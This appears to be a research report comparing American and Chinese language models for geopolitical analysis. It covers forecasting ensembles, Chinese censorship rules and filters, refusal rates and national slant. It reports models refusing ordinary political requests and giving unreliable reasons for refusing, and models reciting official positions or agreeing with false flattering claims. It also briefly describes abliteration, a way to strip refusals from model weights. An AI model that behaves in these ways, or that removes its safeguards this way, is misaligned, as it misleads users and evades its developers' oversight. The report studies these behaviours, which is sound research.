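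Pairing an American model with a Chinese one can improve a forecast. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models on prediction-market questions and found that the best pair was Claude and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Combining them narrowed Claude's gap to the market by 40%, although no pair beat the market. The Chinese model doesn't have to be much weaker than the American one. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash joined the leading group, which was about as accurate as the market, once they could look up information.

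Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, shows that accuracy depends heavily on how a user combines the models' answers. Fifteen models, two of them Chinese, forecast 94 events that came after their training data ended. Douven scored the forecasts by average squared error, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A simple average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. A combination with weights learned from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. *ForecastGym* (2026) also found little benefit from simple averaging, since the mean of four models' forecasts only matched the best single model.

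Douven's weights favoured models whose errors differed from the others', and had almost no relation to each model's accuracy. A model's nationality was also a poor guide to its usefulness. Douven ran a separate analysis 50 times to see which models were useful. A small Qwen model and small models from Meta and Microsoft appeared in every run, while DeepSeek appeared in only 28%. To find weights like Douven's, a ministry would need dozens of past questions with known outcomes, which it may have for forecasts but rarely for recommendations.

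Analysts also ask models to interpret texts, and the choice of model can reverse a conclusion. Yang and Wang repeated a study of economic news on Russian state television, which had found that the channel tended to credit Russian officials with good news. They had several models classify the news items in place of the original human readers. The finding held with some models, but the data from others suggested that the channel tended to blame officials for bad news.

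Two models may disagree because the evidence supports more than one answer, not because one of them has made a mistake. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models classified texts that people had already classified. The models disagreed with each other most on the texts that had also divided the human readers. Many strategic questions would divide human experts too, so an American and a Chinese model may disagree on them for the same reason.

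Researchers have also compared the choices that models make in simulated crises, but these crises have no known correct answers, so the researchers can't tell shared mistakes from shared good judgement. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would use geopolitical forecasts with known outcomes and models of similar size and accuracy, and compare pairs of models from the same country with pairs from different countries.

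## What Chinese and American models decline to say

A second model can't correct a mistake on a subject it avoids. Chinese law requires AI services to keep certain political content out of their answers. American models also refuse some political requests, often for unclear reasons. Sometimes a model refuses openly, and sometimes it gives an answer that looks normal but repeats an official position or leaves out important facts.

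### The Chinese rules

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of public virtues. It also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities.

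Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian affairs.

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use AI without offering it to the public there, so a model built for internal use in China could be much less restricted than the ones foreigners can consult. The rules don't cover services for users abroad either, but those users often get the same model that the developer registered in China.

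A Chinese national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. Developers must sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. They must then filter everything they keep. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

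According to CEIAS, companies show that they comply by submitting 2,000 test questions. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by keeping its answer within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. For a borderline question, reciting the official position is probably safest for the company, because it counts as neither a refusal nor a violation.

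Some of the test questions are ones a strategist might ask. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, includes samples. One is about how to show strength in the South China Sea without raising regional tensions, and another is about how to quietly weaken foreign media through diplomacy. Both are listed as risks to national security or the state's image.

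It is unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt because Chinese companies are rushing to develop new models. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard, and the regulator enforces its rules. After a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

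### Where the censorship acts

Developers can censor a subject in the pretraining text, in post-training or with filters on the running service.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services in English, Simplified Chinese (the standard script in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (common in Taiwan and Hong Kong). They asked each question five times and examined the data passing between their computer and the service to distinguish a filter's block from the model's own refusal. The table gives the share of questions that each filter blocked at least once.

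| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Some filters blocked a question as soon as it was submitted, and did so very consistently. Others acted after a web search or while the model was writing its answer. Filters blocked answers erratically. Of 349 cases where a filter removed an answer at least once, only 29 had the same result in all five attempts, so a user who repeats a question may get an answer the second time.

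The filters also blocked answers to basic political questions. Baidu's filter regularly blocked answers about the sources of tension between the United States and China. Those answers tended to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, it correctly named Xi Jinping. The answer reached their computer, but the screen showed only an error message about a connection problem and inappropriate content.

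### What remains in a downloaded model

A ministry that runs the open weights privately avoids these filters but does not avoid any censorship in the model itself. CEIAS cites the study R1dacted, which found such censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves.

A private copy can be more restricted than the developer's own website. Colville and colleagues compared Kimi-K2-Thinking on Moonshot's international website with the version on Hugging Face, which had no internet access. The Hugging Face version kept close to Chinese government positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website version gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch, but it cut off other answers partway through.

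The researchers think web search probably explains the difference. If so, a ministry that disconnects Kimi from the internet to protect its secrets may get official Chinese positions more often than an ordinary user of the website.

What a model declines to say also depends on its version. Colville and colleagues found almost no official guidance in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but some of the highest levels in R1-0528. DeepSeek made R1-Zero without the usual training on example answers, which suggests that much of the guidance comes from post-training. Newer versions can be more restrictive. Qwen2.5 could discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, but the later Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered.

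Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can include information the answer leaves out. CEIAS cites a 2025 paper in which Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's reasoning that were missing from its final answers or reworded there. Users who run the model themselves can read both the reasoning and the answer.

### Refusals and false answers about China

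In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

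With Chinese prompts, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more reliable. Pan and Xu called a response completely inaccurate if it contained none of the key facts. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 8% for both Baichuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. If the 22% is a share of all responses, including refusals, about a third of the answers DeepSeek gave were completely inaccurate.

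Some of these answers disputed the question. For example, when asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model responded that no official Chinese information described him as one. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that didn't mention the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. A few were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

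All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different training text can't fully explain it.

Pan and Xu think deliberate compliance with Chinese rules is a likely cause, but they caution that their comparison can't prove it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits their explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact refusal rates are a poor guide to current models.

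### Official positions in answers about other countries

CEIAS tested whether these problems also arise when a question isn't about China. In April 2026, it put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models, on subjects ranging from food to foreign policy. Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far unneeded material about China had displaced the country in question. A score of 2 or 3 counted as a failure.

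Kimi K2.5 failed on about a third of the politically sensitive subjects and DeepSeek V3.2 on about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi briefly mentioned Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and China's wish for cooperation. The subject of the question triggered such answers, whether the country involved was friendly or hostile to China.

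The language of the prompt made a large difference for three of the four models. The table shows failure rates on the ten most affected subjects.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Pan and Xu found that language had a much smaller effect, but they measured refusals, mostly on older models. Prompting in English may do more to stop models from reciting positions than to stop them from refusing to answer.

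Taiwan was the most restricted subject. In English, 81% of the answers about Taiwan failed, including some about food and geography. Even GLM-5, which otherwise did well in English, failed half the time.

CEIAS asked each question only once per language and model, and used an AI model to score the answers. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. A ministry's private copy could therefore behave differently. The scores don't measure accuracy, so an answer could score 0 and still be wrong.

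### Retrained and "uncensored" versions

Developers have tried to remove Chinese restrictions from open models. In one method, known as abliteration, the developer compares the model's internal activity on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, looks for a pattern that marks a refusal, and edits the parameters to suppress that pattern. Another is to post-train the model on full answers to questions it used to avoid. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 and released the result as R1 1776.

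Abliteration targets refusals, so it can leave in place the positions a model recites as answers. It also can't supply facts the model never learned. Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek without refusals still gave answers shaped by official guidance. They tested models from ten companies, including products built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this influence.

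In some retrained products, a small change to the prompt brought back the official Chinese position. The Malaysian assistant NurAI, built on DeepSeek's V3, gave balanced information when asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", it said Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. A Japanese model built on Qwen acknowledged Japan's control of the Senkaku Islands when asked about them by that name, but described them as Chinese territory when the prompt included their Chinese name, Diaoyu.

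These examples show that Chinese positions can survive retraining, but not that they are impossible to remove. NurAI's developers were mainly adapting a model to Islamic law, and the Japanese company wanted a small model that worked well in Japanese. Colville and colleagues also report no failure rates, and they repeated questions only when they doubted the first answer.

Compressing an uncensored model to fit a user's hardware can also bring its restrictions back, according to studies cited by Colville and colleagues. The largest Chinese models need a lot of memory, so a ministry may have to compress them. It should then test the compressed copy rather than the original.

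Retraining can also make a cross-check less useful. If a developer uses an American model's answers to fill the gaps in a Chinese one, the two may agree on those subjects because one was trained on the other's answers. Models labeled "uncensored" can still refuse questions. In Pan and Xu's test, an uncensored version of Llama 2 refused more often than any other American model, though its rate was only 2.8%.

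### Refusals by American models

American models also have gaps. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six developers, including Meta's Llama. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it asked the models, in English, for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

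On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer places. The rates varied widely, as the results for eight of the ten models show.

| Model | Country | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
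| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | US | 0% | 0% |

On this task, DeepSeek's models were no more restrictive than several American ones. But the Board used all the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional content filters turned off, so DeepSeek's own app could well have blocked more.

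Taiwan was an exception among the freer places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four places. The Board's table gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25% for Taiwan, but the Board's text gives 0%. The table's Gemini and DeepSeek rows seem to be swapped, since the numbers match the overall rates only if the rows are switched back. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 25% of the Taiwan requests. Beijing would have no obvious reason to protect Taiwan's government from criticism, so these refusals may reflect caution about the whole subject.

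The Board couldn't determine why the models behaved as they did, and it warned that the reasons they gave were unreliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Xi Jinping on the grounds that it couldn't do so for any political leader, but it produced all five flyers requested about Donald Trump.

The Board's questions about whether a government had done a good job or deserved support are somewhat closer to strategic advice than flyers and poems are. The models refused 41% of these questions, with no difference between the two groups of places. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were especially reluctant to give an opinion, while Grok, Llama and both DeepSeek models almost always gave one. A user who wants a plain verdict on a foreign government may therefore get one from a Chinese model when an American one declines.

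American models can also leave out facts without refusing. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) compared answers to the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, and found signs of bias from censored training text in every popular model it tested. When asked about the Uyghurs in Traditional characters, ChatGPT described surveillance and mass detention, but in Simplified characters it mentioned only some tension between Uyghurs and Han Chinese.

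### Why a visible refusal does less harm

Neither a refusal nor a recited position gives the user a second opinion, but the recited position is more dangerous because the user can mistake it for one.

Suppose a Chinese model avoids 60% of the questions on a sensitive subject and gets 80% of the others right. If it avoids questions by refusing, its remaining answers are still useful. A yes is four times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, so a user who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that to 80% after a yes.

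Suppose instead that the model answers yes to those 60% because yes is the official position. It would then affirm 92% of true claims (60% plus 80% of the remaining 40%) and 68% of false ones. A yes would be only 1.35 times as likely if the claim is true, so the same user's confidence should rise only to about 58%. If the user could recognise and ignore the recited answers, a yes to the remaining claims would again be four times as likely for a true claim as for a false one.

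Some recited answers are easy to recognise. They are often short, without the usual headings and lists, and they repeat official phrases such as "non-interference in internal affairs" and "community with a shared future for mankind".

An answer that contains no forecast can look like disagreement. Suppose an American model predicts that the Philippines would let US forces use its bases in a war over Taiwan, while the Chinese model's answer is that Manila respects the one-China principle. The second answer doesn't predict what Manila would do, so it isn't evidence against the first.

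Omissions are harder to notice. If the American model lists a split in China's leadership among the risks of a long blockade and the Chinese model doesn't, the user can see the difference. If both leave it out, their answers will agree and the user will have no reason to look further.

It is harder to establish whether developers train models to omit criticism. Colville and colleagues wrote the start of a Qwen model's reasoning about what its training required it to write about China, then had the model continue. The model produced rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. But the opening already implied that such rules existed, so the model may have invented them. CEIAS notes that the China Media Project got neutral rules when it tried the same approach for the United States, Kenya and Belgium. This makes the result more convincing, though it doesn't show what Alibaba's instructions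 were.

### Which strategic questions are most affected

The tests suggest a rough ranking of subjects by how likely a Chinese model is to refuse or to recite an official position. The CEIAS percentages below are averages across the four models it tested.

| Subject | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, including other countries' policies towards it | Very high | CEIAS: 71% of answers on other countries' Taiwan policies failed in English, 95% in Chinese |
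| South China Sea | High | CEIAS: high failure rates for all four models |
| China's leaders, dissent and internal stability | High | Pan and Xu: refusals of 10% to 60%; Ablove and colleagues: filters blocked even a question about who leads China |
| Other countries' internal politics | Medium in English, high in Chinese | CEIAS: 23% of answers about the treatment of political opposition failed in English, 65% in Chinese |
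| International order, UN reform, the coup in Myanmar | Medium | CEIAS: moderate failure rates for Kimi and DeepSeek |
| Alliances, technology, trade and the economy | Low | CEIAS: clear answers from all four models on alliances and most economic and technological subjects |

The evidence is mixed on how openly Chinese models discuss conflicts between other countries. DeepSeek readily gave GZERO Media's journalists odds for peace in Ukraine. But according to CEIAS, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek conceals key information about Estonia's security and inserts Chinese propaganda. CEIAS included the war in Ukraine among its own 40 subjects but published no separate rate for it.

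The low rating for trade means only that the models rarely gave official statements instead of answers. Their answers could still favour China in less obvious ways. CEIAS also asked general questions about each country's economy, not whether a particular set of sanctions or export controls would work.

Many strategic questions combine several subjects, and one sensitive subject may be enough to trigger a recited answer. A question about how a blockade of Taiwan would affect chip supplies is partly about trade, but the model will probably treat it as a question about Taiwan.

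## How each country's models lean on international questions

A model can answer an international question in full and still favour one country. A second model, from the other country, helps reveal or offset that slant mainly when the second model leans the opposite way.

### How researchers measure a lean

A single answer rarely reveals a lean. A model that blames China for a collision at sea may be right. Researchers therefore change one detail of a question, such as a country's name, and check whether the model's judgement changes.

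The most direct way to measure a model's lean is to swap the countries in a scenario. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote short incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. They put each country in both roles and asked models which had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, because a model with a real preference should then name the other country. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this check reliably enough for the main analysis.

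Another method is to test both a claim and its reverse, because some models agree with almost anything. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, then whether it would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it. They scored each answer from −2 (strongly pro-China) to +2 (strongly pro-US). A model that agrees with both versions scores +1 and −1, which average to 0, while a model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores +1 both times. France's Mistral Small agreed with claims more readily than any other model, but its average was a near-neutral +0.05. The wording affected Qwen3.6 Plus just as much, but its average was −0.73.

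Forced-choice questions are easy to score but differ from how people normally use models. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) instead asked models to write texts such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as favourable, neutral or critical. The researchers chose it from six candidates because its labels best matched human ones, but it is itself an American model.

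A fourth method changes only the named supporter of a policy. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) had models score two proposals from 0 to 100, adding one sentence to each that named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter.

The simplest method is to ask a model to rate countries or leaders, but the results are the hardest to interpret. A low rating for Vladimir Putin could reflect a slant against Russia or a judgement about the invasion of Ukraine. Ratings are more informative when researchers compare them between models or languages.

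A fair test must also be able to detect a lean in either direction. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias*, checked 7,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high for Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment. DeepSeek's answers in Simplified Chinese contained much more of both than o3-mini-high's, but its answers in English contained almost none. The researchers, most of whom work at Taiwan AI Labs, did not check for American propaganda or anti-Chinese sentiment, so their test could not have detected a pro-American slant in either model.

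None of these methods measures accuracy. A score of 0 on Guey and colleagues' scale is halfway between two political positions, but the truth about a particular question may be closer to one of them.

### Model origin and prompt language

Lim and Röttger took their 60 issues from about 13,400 news articles. Half were about China and came from the American press, such as cyber-espionage, and half were about the United States and came from the Chinese press, such as gun violence. They combined these with 100 writing tasks, three framings and two languages to make 36,000 prompts for each of four models. The table shows the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from their results.

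| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | +12 | +19 | −22 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | +3 | +8 | −28 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −6 | −14 | −18 | +23 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −6 | −16 | −14 | +28 |

When prompted in English about China issues, all four models wrote more critical texts than favourable ones, and the Chinese models were only slightly less critical. Changing the prompt language had a much larger effect. GPT-4o-mini shifted 36 points when prompted in Chinese, whereas in English it differed from DeepSeek by only four points.

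On US issues, the American models were favourable on balance and the Chinese models were critical, in both languages. The gap was wider when the prompts were in Chinese. The American models didn't become more critical of US issues in Chinese, which is evidence against the idea that each language simply favours its own country.

The totals are only a rough guide to national slant, because a favourable text isn't always favourable to the country in the column heading. For example, the US issues include China's panda diplomacy and closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States. The China issues came from American newspapers, which tend to cover disputes, so a critical text about them isn't necessarily biased. Comparing models on the same issue mostly avoids these problems.

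Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and model origin using a measure of how much two sets of labels differ, where 0 means identical. On China issues, the average difference was about 0.11 between languages and 0.08 between American and Chinese models. On US issues, origin had the larger effect, at 0.06 compared with 0.04 for language. Origin mattered clearly more than language for American influence in Latin America, the response to Houthi attacks in the Red Sea and US economic policy. The two effects were about equal for American policy on Taiwan and export controls on semiconductors.

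The researchers describe language as the stronger influence on questions of Chinese sovereignty and human rights, but in their figures a model's country of origin had the larger effect on two topics. On the treatment of Uyghurs, the difference was 0.47 between American and Chinese models and 0.17 between languages. On Tibet, the figures were 0.41 and 0.17. Language had the larger effect on less sensitive subjects, such as China's response to COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance.

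Guey and colleagues found that a model's country of origin and the language used mattered about equally. The current version of their study covers seven topics and 11 models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five Chinese models leaned towards China, averaging −0.75. The five American models ranged from −0.28 to +0.52 and averaged +0.12, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish any of them from neutral. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has no obvious interest in finding that Chinese models favour China.

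Asking in Mandarin instead of English moved every one of the 11 models towards China, by an average of 0.84 points. Asking in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12 points, so most of the change is specific to Mandarin rather than a result of using a language other than English.

### Why origin matters more for refusals

Pan and Xu's finding that origin affects refusals much more than language does is compatible with these results if, as is likely, refusals and stances come from different parts of training. A developer has to teach a model to avoid a subject, and only Chinese developers have a legal duty to do so for Chinese politics. A stance can come from ordinary text in the prompt language, so an American model can change its position in Chinese without any rule that makes it refuse.

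Lim and Röttger's data fit this explanation. The models refused only 0.2% to 5.3% of prompts, depending on the model, language and group of issues, so the study mostly measured stance. The refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. On Chinese foreign surveillance, the published averages imply that the Chinese models refused 36% to 38% of prompts in Chinese but only 3% to 6% in English. The American models refused no more than 6% in either language. Chinese prompts therefore produced many refusals only in models whose developers had apparently trained them to refuse.

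The two findings also agree on the most restricted subjects. A model's country of origin affected its stance most on Uyghurs and Tibet, the subjects on which Chinese developers have the strongest reason to control a model's answers.

### How models judge governments and their proposals

On questions about other governments, Chinese models often share a preference for Western governments. Chupilkin used two deliberately dull proposals, a shared platform for customs paperwork and another for reporting cyberattacks. Each model scored each version ten times, first with a number alone and then with a short justification. The table gives the average scores for three of the four supporters.

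| Model | US, number only | China, number only | Russia, number only | US, with reasons | China, with reasons | Russia, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 67 | 63 | 82 | 70 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 55 | 57 | 72 | 54 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 50 | 36 | 85 | 69 | 52 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85 | 85 | 81 | 75 | 62 | 48 |

When DeepSeek gave only a number, it scored proposals almost the same whether they had American or Chinese support. When it also had to give reasons, it scored proposals with Chinese support 13 points lower than those with American support, about the same gap as in GPT-5. The second result is more relevant because an analyst will nearly always want reasons.

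The models' explanations followed the same pattern, often treating American or European support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of surveillance or political risk. DeepSeek's justification for one low score was that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives".

Some of this caution may be sensible. A European ministry has good reason to ask who would see its reports of cyberattacks, and Claude's penalty for Chinese support was larger on the security proposal (27 points) than on the customs one (eight). The same penalty would make little sense for a ministry in Beijing. The model has no information about who is asking unless the user provides it, so it may apply a Western government's concerns to everyone.

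Chupilkin's test used only two proposals and one Chinese model, but ratings of leaders show a similar pattern. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about the leaders of each of 197 countries. In English, all eight rated democratic leaders higher on average than authoritarian ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, the gap was 0.18 for DeepSeek and 0.19 for Qwen, slightly more than GPT-4o's 0.15. In Mandarin, the gap shrank for six of the eight models, and DeepSeek's fell to 0.05.

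In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rate six leaders on four areas of policy for *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025). DeepSeek gave favourable ratings to Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and consistently rated Macron above Xi Jinping. But it rated Xi and Vladimir Putin higher than the other three models did, and it rated Xi higher still in Simplified Chinese. When asked in English to rate countries and territories, it put Taiwan and Japan highest, a result the Chinese government would be unlikely to want.

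DeepSeek favoured Western leaders in its own answers, but it was more favourable to Xi than Western models were. For a cross-check, comparing the models with each other shows how they differ, but only comparing the answers within each model shows whether both lean the same way.

A favourable view of a leader can also affect a model's judgement of facts. Chang and colleagues told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard a leader, then asked how much they agreed with false claims, such as the claim that Putin had knelt before Xi. The more favourable the assigned view, the more the models agreed with flattering false claims. The researchers assigned these views, so the experiment doesn't show how many false claims a model accepts because of its own lean.

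On history questions, the models' answers matched their countries of origin less closely. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked four models to compare two countries' views of 109 historical events. For disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time and the Chinese view 19%. GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American view 71% of the time. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 most often called the two views equally correct, and chose the American view 31% of the time and the Chinese view 21%. The American model Llama 4 Maverick answered much like Qwen2.5.

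These figures come from only 14 events, and the American statement may sometimes have been more accurate. Asking for an unbiased answer changed little. But when the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese view at least 93% of the time. An analyst who wants only China's arguments can therefore get them from an American model.

Models from both countries can lean against the United States. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. The models were slightly more willing to help someone on China's side weaken an American or allied target than the reverse. Models from both countries leaned the same way, and the researchers found no effect of the developer's country. Swapping the sides changed refusal rates by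 at most 1.7 percentage points.

### Where an American lean could come from

Chinese models also rate democratic leaders higher in English. The most obvious explanation is that both countries' models learn from English-language text in which democracy is often the standard for judging governments. Distillation from American models could have the same effect. Both explanations are inferences, since nobody has traced such answers to particular English sources.

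Bladon and Bent's experiment suggests that post-training is another source. They compared seven small models before and after post-training, using English prompts. They expressed each model's preference as log-odds, where 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and a negative number means the model favours the other country.

Before post-training, six of the seven models were fairly close to neutral. The exception, GLM-4, may already have had some post-training when its developer released it. Post-training moved all three Western models (Llama, Google's Gemma and France's Mistral) away from China, by 0.7 to 2.0. It moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and the fourth, Yi, slightly away. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which went from −0.15 to +2.91 (odds of about 18 to 1).

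Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and six moves in the expected direction could easily happen by chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and when it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country. DeepSeek also moved away from China in Chupilkin's test when it had to give reasons.

Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any developer intended these changes. Training a model to be helpful or avoid harm might alter its view of a country as a side effect. The unfinished models may also have had preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal, so the paper's title overstates what its evidence shows.

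The results are still compatible with Waight and colleagues' finding that state media in the training text affects answers. Even before post-training, all seven models leaned more towards China when prompted in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. Post-training didn't reliably increase this gap. So the effect of prompt language may come mainly from pretraining, while post-training may account for more of the difference between developers. This explanation fits the studies so far, but no experiment has tested it directly on a large commercial model.

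Company policies are a third possible source. Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its published principles, tells its models not to help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's principles oppose eroding civic participation. These rules name no country, but they could make a model more critical of one-party states, because judging whether power is legitimate involves judging political systems. No published experiment has removed these rules from a model to see how its foreign-policy answers change.

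The US government also sets conditions for the models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its examples of bias concern matters such as race and gender rather than foreign policy, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. The order doesn't require models to present the United States favourably, whereas China's rules explicitly prohibit content that harms the nation's image.

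The order could still affect foreign-policy answers indirectly. A company that wants federal contracts may avoid answers that officials could call ideological, and officials may be quicker to apply that label to criticism of their own policies. This is speculation because no study has compared a model's foreign-policy answers before and after its developer changed it to comply.

*America's AI Action Plan*, published the same month, calls for the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, but not to test whether American models repeat Washington's positions on other countries.

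### Whether the two leans offset each other

American and Chinese models lean in opposite directions on some topics and in the same direction on others. The table shows the average scores that Guey and colleagues found for each group on each topic, with English and Mandarin combined, and adds the midpoint between the two groups. Negative scores indicate a lean towards China, and positive scores indicate a lean towards the United States.

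| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.82 | −0.68 | +0.07 |
| Xinjiang | +0.19 | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| South China Sea | +0.14 | −0.94 | −0.40 |
| Belt and Road (China's overseas infrastructure programme) | +0.23 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.87 | +0.03 | +0.45 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | −0.58 |
| The dollar and BRICS (a group of emerging economies) | −1.02 | −1.16 | −1.09 |

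Averaging the answers of American and Chinese models nearly cancels their leans only on Taiwan. On the South China Sea, Xinjiang and Belt and Road, the American models are close to neutral, so adding a Chinese model moves the average further from neutral. On technology, the Chinese models are neutral, so adding one reduces the American models' lean. On trade and the dollar, both groups lean towards China, so adding a model from the other country leaves most of the lean in place.

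Each row depends on one claim and its reverse, so a different question about Taiwan might produce a different result. The midpoint also isn't necessarily the truth. For example, if China is gaining ground against the dollar, a model that leans towards China on that subject may be right.

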